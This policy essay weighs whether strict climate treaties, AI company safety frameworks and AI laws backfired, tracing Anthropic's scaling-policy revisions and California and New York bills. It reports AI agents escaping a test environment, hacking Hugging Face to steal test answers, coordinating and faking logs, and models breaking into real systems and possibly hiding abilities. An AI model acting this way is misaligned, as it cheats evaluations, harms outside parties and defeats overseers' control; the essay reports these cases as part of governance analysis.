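The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 37 industrialised countries, according to Harstad. Together they were to cut emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. In *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, Barrett called the protocol "an example of how not to construct a treaty".

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Two objections were its cost and its lack of limits for China, India and other developing countries. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997, before the negotiations ended, against any treaty that exempted developing countries. A milder American target wouldn't have met the second objection.

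Negotiators then relaxed the terms for several of the remaining countries (Finus 2008, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*). Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. The treaty required a country that missed its target to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. Canada avoided this by leaving before the first period ended.

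The countries that stayed all met their targets, though some had to buy emission credits. Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of compliance record. Much of the fall in emissions came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, which happened before anyone signed.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Each country sets its own target, which isn't legally binding, and reports on its progress. Harstad counts 195 signatories. He argues that the change made sense because emerging economies had become too important to leave out.

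Paris has had mixed results. Global emissions have continued to rise, but in 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. Some of that improvement comes from cheaper solar panels and batteries, and nobody can say exactly how much Paris contributed. Even with the weaker design, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

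Kyoto is therefore good evidence that an agreement with binding targets can lose members when they can leave without penalty. It is much weaker evidence that the targets backfired, because a Paris-style agreement in 1997 might have led to smaller cuts in the countries that did comply, and might have lost the United States anyway.

### Kyoto as a lesson for AI

In *Rules for Robots* (2023), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Broughel compares today's debate about catastrophic AI risks with the climate debate of the 1990s. He borrows three questions from a 1997 essay against the Kyoto Protocol by the institute's founder, Fred Smith: is the danger real, how large is it, and can policy reduce it at a reasonable cost? A solution that costs too much won't happen, even if everyone agrees there is a problem.

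Broughel then compares prevention, such as licensing or a pause, with resilience, his term for relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with harm. A pause might stop careful developers while rogue states and criminals carry on. He finds that resilience does better in four of eight scenarios and prevention never clearly wins, so he favours resilience as the default. He also notes that the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol but roughly met what would have been its target.

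That last claim doesn't hold for the years the treaty covered. Kyoto would have required American emissions to average 7% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. In 2012, they were still about 5% above the 1990 level, according to the government's own inventory. They fell later, partly because power companies switched from coal to cheap natural gas, so a country can cut emissions without a treaty.

Counting scenarios isn't a good way to choose a default, either. It gives a future in which AI is harmless the same weight as one in which it causes a catastrophe, however likely each is and however many lives are at stake. Broughel accepts that society may get only one chance to respond to an existential risk, and wealth wouldn't help if nobody survived.

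His concern about those who stay outside is more persuasive, and Kyoto's history supports it better than the rest of his argument. Kyoto set no limits for the countries whose emissions were growing fastest, and the United States used that as a reason to leave. A pause that bound only some AI developers could face the same objection. This is a reason to cover the main competitors, but it doesn't show that the requirement itself should be weak.

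### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security suggests that weak terms are not enough to bring in every major developer. Six countries and ten companies signed this voluntary declaration in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among them. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but agreed to no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth.

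The United States, China, Google and Meta still didn't sign the text that the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration states that no country or company can manage all the risks alone.

The absences may have had little to do with what the Call required. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign another non-binding declaration at an AI summit in Paris, while China signed. Google and Meta both joined the more specific Seoul commitments of 2024, which set a deadline for the safety frameworks and asked each company to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If demanding requirements were the main obstacle, Google and Meta should have been more willing to sign the Paris Call than the Seoul commitments.

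Other things changed between 2024 and 2026, including governments, competition and what companies knew about the burden of such promises, so comparing two agreements can't settle the question. A stricter Paris Call might also have lost some of its sixteen signatories. But it could not have driven away Google, Meta, China or the United States, because they had already declined the mild version.

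## What happened when AI developers set demanding requirements for themselves?

A company can abandon its own safety framework more easily than a country can leave a treaty, because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and dropped the policy's most demanding promise in February 2026. Anthropic and its critics have both explained their positions at length, so this is an unusually well-documented case of an AI developer deciding that it had asked too much of itself.

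### A promise to pause

The policy relied on if-then commitments. For example, Anthropic promised that if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have stronger safeguards against misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Anthropic (2026), the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to know more by the time it needed them.

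A company that promises to have safeguards before it trains a dangerous model has in effect promised to stop if they aren't ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

Anthropic's restrictions always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how this "escape clause" grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

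Anthropic hoped the policy would put pressure on its own staff, encourage rivals to adopt something similar and build agreement about when AI was becoming dangerous. It recognised that one company might not be able to safeguard the most capable models alone, but hoped governments would be helping by then.

### How the policy changed

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First if-then commitments |
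| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less frequent tests, less prescriptive safeguards, broader escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Implied duty to pause removed, roadmap and risk reports added |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | AI research threshold redefined, more oversight of outside reviews |

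Some of the early changes corrected rules that had worked badly. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to a few small breaches during the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the short deadline had led staff to test often instead of testing well.

The May 2025 change is harder to see as routine. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, just before it first put ASL-3 into effect that month. It argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal one. That may be right, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's permission to narrow the requirement.

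Another threshold applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of misalignment, meaning that the model might pursue goals its developer didn't intend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly hard and depended on subjective assessments. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. By then, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer, so it hadn't simply avoided the work.

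### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, whatever its rivals do. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a highly capable model. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations, but it no longer promises to follow them if its rivals don't.

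The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with no penalty for missing them except embarrassment. By April 2026, it had met two of the first goals, including one to launch research projects on unusually strong security. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers some models that the company uses only internally and explains why it thinks their benefits justify their risks.

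Some if-then commitments remain in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model, it clearly leads its competitors, and it can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. As Williams and Freund point out, this reverses the old arrangement, in which Anthropic started from a high standard and reserved the right to lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

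### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the revision. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the following month. He has an interest in defending Anthropic, since he works there and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. But he saw from inside the company how the policy worked, and he accepts part of the blame for the original design.

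His best example of success is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. To meet ASL-3, the company built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

The policy also helped coordinate people who had other work. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure partners selling access to the models used the same protections. A public deadline with the leadership's support made it harder for any one team to put the work off. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have achieved as much without something like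 the policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

The effect on security was less clear. Anthropic hired more security staff and limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a large file of model weights unnoticed. Karnofsky thinks this was reasonable, but worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company more broadly.

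Staff understood the next tier to require protection against government-backed attackers, and the leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. RAND, an American research organisation, had said that its highest security level was currently impossible to reach and would probably require help from national security agencies. Staff could either gamble on very ambitious projects or make ordinary improvements and hope that the models didn't reach the thresholds.

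The requirement also affected how staff judged their models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to stop or slow down, at great cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he thinks the pressure would have grown.

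Andreoni argued that juries may become less willing to convict as penalties rise. His argument applies well to Anthropic, which judged whether its own models had crossed a threshold and bore the consequences if they had. Suppose its staff think there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed one. They may well declare it crossed to be safe if that means a month of extra security work, but if it means a year without new models, they have reason to ask for stronger evidence first. Gathering that evidence can take so long that the company has a more powerful model by the time the results are ready, as happened with a laboratory trial on biological risks.

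The same uncertainty weakened the argument that a pause would warn the public of danger. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused at such a moment would look alarmist, and that less careful rivals would take its place.

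He concludes that a developer's goals should be "ambitious but achievable". He suggests that a runner trying to beat a personal best will finish a race faster than one trying to break the world record. The goals should also still look worthwhile if circumstances change, because a company can spend years on a safeguard that turns out to matter less than the alternatives. They should also provide as much safety as possible for the burden they impose. If staff think a requirement is too burdensome for what it achieves, he expects them to follow its wording rather than its purpose, neglect better work and turn against safety measures in general. The employees in the compliance budget study behaved similarly.

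This is a plausible account of how a strict promise can do harm, but it comes from a single insider, and its most important part concerns judgments that outsiders couldn't check. Karnofsky's rule is also easier to apply in hindsight. In 2023 he thought that companies would push back against goals they couldn't reach, and that some seemingly impossible goals might be achievable. He wasn't foolish to think so, given what happened with the vinyl chloride manufacturers.

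### The critics

Williams and Freund agree that the old promise had become hard to defend. They say Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could also have used its escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, which is the option they prefer. They also value the risk reports. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a risk report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead won't cause the same alarm.

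They also fear that other companies will follow. Eleven had published frameworks of their own, many modelled on Anthropic's, and could now weaken their promises without adding the new reports. Anthropic could have reduced this danger by keeping a larger number of firm commitments that would have been only a small burden. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on the roadmap's goals, or a requirement for the board to approve the release of very capable models. Karnofsky's argument against unachievable promises doesn't apply to either suggestion.

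Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its promise, but argues that people had relied on that promise and that the company must accept the consequences. The old escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival had already created the danger. He objects that the company is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first.

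He also quotes what employees said when the policy was new. After a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the written conditions were clear, not that they would never change. But Drake Thomas, another employee, accepts that he and many colleagues made the promise sound much firmer than it turned out to be, and that this deserves criticism. Habryka and Thomas both say that Karnofsky was consistent from the start.

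The academic Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contends that Anthropic employees used the company's policy to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict laws. If so, an ambitious promise could have made the world less safe by replacing a law that would have been harder to abandon. Thomas replies that the aim was to show that if-then commitments worked, so that governments would require them. Several governments later required safety frameworks, though not specific safeguards or pauses. Neither side has shown what legislators would have done if Anthropic had promised less.

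Some critics drew a broader lesson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that as far as he could recall, AI companies that promised to do something expensive for safety later had always backed out when the time came. He named one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company, DeepMind, and sold it to Google with a promise of an ethics board. The journalist Garrison Lovely called self-regulation "a farce".

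This loss of trust penalizes companies for abandoning voluntary promises, even if the penalty is too small to stop them. It falls hardest on companies that promised a lot. A reader of Mowshowitz's article complained that the safety community was punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than it punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. A company that sees this might decide to promise as little as possible.

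### Are the new reports candid?

Karnofsky predicted that staff would find it easier to be honest about risk once a bad result no longer forced the company to stop. The first report claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research, but METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

The second report, from August 2026, contains several admissions a company might prefer not to make. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed, and raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists ways its assessment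 could be wrong. For instance, the company's models might be better at hiding their abilities, or might notice more often that someone is testing them.

METR's staff examined the section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

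The reviewers could also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These suggested that the public version gave too favourable an impression of the company's monitoring, which was an important point. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither. The review was fairly light, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on what Anthropic had written in the full report.

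METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Thresholds can evidently remain hard to judge even when no pause depends on them.

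METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment as well as the company's.

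Outside review can also make a company check its own work again. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

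Overall, the reports look more candid than a company's usual publicity but less complete than the evidence reviewers saw. The policy requires outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model above the automated research threshold. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can now request a review at any time. Anthropic has so far invited reviewers voluntarily, and it could stop doing so.

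### OpenAI's version of the escape clause

OpenAI has reserved a similar right to relax its safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, and also during development if the model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

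OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These terms are stricter in some ways than Anthropic's old clause. OpenAI can adjust its requirements only if a rival has already released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold.

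The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 5% chance of a disaster, and another developer would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its own safeguards. The developer could reasonably call that a small increase. If ten developers each did the same, the chance would rise to 7%. Each would have kept its promise, even though the least careful company had led them all to relax their safeguards.

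A conditional promise does have an advantage, because it can give rivals a reason to join. In the race model by Han and colleagues, teams that sign a pledge take precautions only if their rival has signed too. Clauses like OpenAI's could work the same way if competitors wanted each other to stay careful. But such a clause gives a company no reason to stay careful if it expects to gain when others relax, or doesn't care what they do. Karnofsky believes some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

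### Too strict, or nobody to enforce it?

Anthropic kept its voluntary promise to build ASL-3, at what it considered a reasonable cost, even though no outside body enforced it. The lack of an enforcer therefore can't fully explain why the company abandoned its promise to build the higher tier. That tier was far more expensive, and part of it may have been technically impossible.

Even so, Anthropic didn't meet the achievable standard perfectly. It relaxed the security requirement just before it was due to take effect, and missed the gap in its classifiers for eleven months. An outside inspector might have objected to the relaxed requirement and found the gap sooner.

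An enforcer could also have changed what was achievable. Anthropic's main argument against pausing is that its rivals would keep developing AI. The Clean Air Act solved a similar problem for American carmakers by binding all of them. A law that bound all frontier developers could solve it for a pause, at least within the countries that adopted it. Such a law couldn't by itself secure a company's computers against the world's best spies, although government help might.

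Showing that the strict promise backfired would require showing that a milder policy in 2023 would have produced more safety. With such a policy, Anthropic might have promised only ASL-3 and a list of goals, built the same classifiers and avoided the pressure over thresholds. Or its safety staff might have had less influence, and its rivals might have copied a weaker policy. The higher tier never took effect, so the harm Karnofsky describes is distorted plans and pressure on judgments, which nobody outside the company has measured. On the evidence so far, the policy looks more like a shortfall than a backfire, because it produced real safeguards at one level and very little at the next.

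Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay could be a better test. One applies only while the company clearly leads its competitors, and the other only if those competitors all have strong safeguards. Anthropic will decide for itself whether either condition holds.

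## How have AI companies responded to demanding laws?

A law can take that kind of decision away from a company, but American laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish and follow their own safety rules. Legislators in California and New York first passed stricter bills. California's governor vetoed one, and New York's governor signed the other only after legislators agreed to weaken it.

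### California's two bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have been the first American law on frontier AI safety. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to keep the ability to shut it down. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee the industry.

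This was fairly mild by the standards of the Clean Air Act. Salib (2025), a law professor who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, points out in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that developers could choose their own precautions, private parties couldn't sue, and the penalties were unlikely to ruin anyone.

Many technology companies, including OpenAI, fought the bill anyway, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight members of Congress from California called the dangers "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

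Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection is about which models the bill covered, not how much it required. It can't fully explain the veto, because the law Newsom signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

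That law, SB 53, kept a duty to report certain serious incidents but left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement, state board and ban on releasing dangerous models. Legislators also narrowed it as it moved through the Assembly. In July 2025, the committee proposed exempting developers with revenues below $100 million a year. In the final version, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million a year.

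SB 1047 plausibly backfired by crowding out a milder bill. The day before the veto, Newsom signed a different AI bill, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. He might therefore also have signed a law like SB 53, which could then have taken effect in January 2025 instead of January 2026. The gain would have been modest, since most of the largest developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The veto was also useful because Newsom then convened the expert group whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53.

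### An attack that the milder law missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

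California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but OpenAI didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face to the state. A deputy director of the state's emergency services office told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The final law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also covered damage to "money or property", so it might have applied to the attack.

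A report to the state wouldn't have stopped the attack, and OpenAI disclosed it anyway. But the company let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate only on the condition that they didn't assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor with legal powers might not have accepted those terms.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's text partly supports him. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own or its controls failed, as long as the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Its annual audits would also have begun in 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped sponsor SB 53, says more cautiously that California could have begun setting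 up mandatory audits earlier.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and that no other major AI developer had yet asked for changes. The proposal was narrow, requiring developers to monitor for conduct that could both breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Still, it would require more of OpenAI than the version of SB 53 the company had opposed a year earlier.

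The lack of a reporting duty didn't protect OpenAI from the state, either. In November, California sued the company under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true. But a company that considers only the AI law could badly underestimate its legal risk.

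### Has anyone broken SB 53?

No court or regulator has found that a developer violated SB 53. The best-documented accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and all of them concern OpenAI.

The first allegation came in February 2026, a few weeks after California's new AI safety law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classified its cybersecurity risk as "high". At that level, the company's framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company conceded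 that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", though Calvin read the same documents and disagreed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

The second set of accusations is about unpublished risk tiers. In May, OpenAI published a new framework that promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for either. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year. OpenAI did publish tests under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says these don't assess loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

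The possible fines are small, at most $3 million for three violations, but the dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them. A developer can defend itself more easily if its promises are vague, because critics have less to check. Even so, the law gave outsiders a basis for the complaint. Before 2026, OpenAI could have ignored its own framework without risking any fine under SB 53.

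### New York's bill, before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training and required them to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate precautions against disasters. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

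| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |
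| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Amended before taking effect | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Hochul's changes removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. But the final version kept the shorter reporting deadline and created an office to oversee developers, so it is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. New York's legislators had started with a much more demanding bill, but two states are too few to show that this is a reliable strategy for getting a stricter law, especially as Hochul could copy a law that California had already passed.

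Salib defended the original bill while it awaited Hochul's signature. Critics had complained about vague terms, poorly funded enforcement and burdens on smaller companies, and he replied that these objections would apply to almost any law. Several critics also wanted Congress to set a single national standard, but he saw no prospect of one soon. He argued that defeating a reasonable state bill would probably lead to a worse law or none. The same argument could be made against advocates of demanding laws who turn down a mild bill in the hope of a stronger one.

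### Mild laws had opponents too

Industry opposition has extended to disclosure laws and other light requirements. In late 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which only requires developers to describe their training data. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company also sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 when it was already what the committee called a "light-touch" bill.

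Some opponents wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that would have blocked mild and strict laws alike. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. One reason for such a ban is that a company may find fifty different mild laws harder to follow than one strict law. Making each state's bill milder does little to address that concern.

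### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. One way to meet them is to follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its requirements are much more extensive than SB 53's and include detailed risk assessments and outside evaluation.

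OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Although xAI went to court over a disclosure law in California, it accepted the most demanding safety text of the three by signing the code's safety chapter. It signed only that chapter and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation.

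A company that refuses to sign the code gains less freedom than a country that leaves a treaty, because the Act still applies to it. Meta, which refused, has to show that it complies in some other way and can expect closer scrutiny from the European Commission. This may explain why so many developers signed. The code has also had some influence outside Europe. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers the same four kinds of risk that developers must assess under the code. By adopting them, OpenAI made itself answerable for them in California.

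The EU has moved to delay other parts of the AI Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November, the Commission proposed waiting until as late as December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments reached a provisional deal on the delay in May 2026.

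Lobbying contributed to the delay, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also late. OSHA's rule on metal presses had a similar problem, because it depended on certifiers who never appeared. The delay didn't affect the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of those models in August 2026.

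### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also try to change who writes the laws. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

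Published totals for this spending differ widely because they count different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two AI networks, in the primaries only |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The first figure comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and the second from a tracker that Stan cites. The third comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which attributes $170 million of it to cryptocurrency. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which agrees with the tracker's figure.

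The networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, came second in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

Bores's loss is weak evidence about whether voters wanted weaker rules, because his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A legislator might still conclude from it that writing an AI safety law can end a career.

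By autumn, Leading the Future had become more cautious. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were sure to win. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the country's closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

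The spending also helped to create its own opposition. Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and Andrews turned her opponent's links to the industry into a nickname. Meng and Rode found that opponents of the Waxman-Markey climate bill got more for each dollar of lobbying than its supporters did, but lobbying can be done quietly, unlike television advertising. Much of the public anger was about jobs and data centres, though, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. That anger would probably have hurt the industry's candidates even if nobody had proposed a safety law.

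### Chips built to fit under the limit

The clearest example of AI firms working around a demanding rule involves export limits on AI chips. The United States uses these limits to protect national security by keeping the most powerful chips from China. They have been in force longer than any law on AI models.

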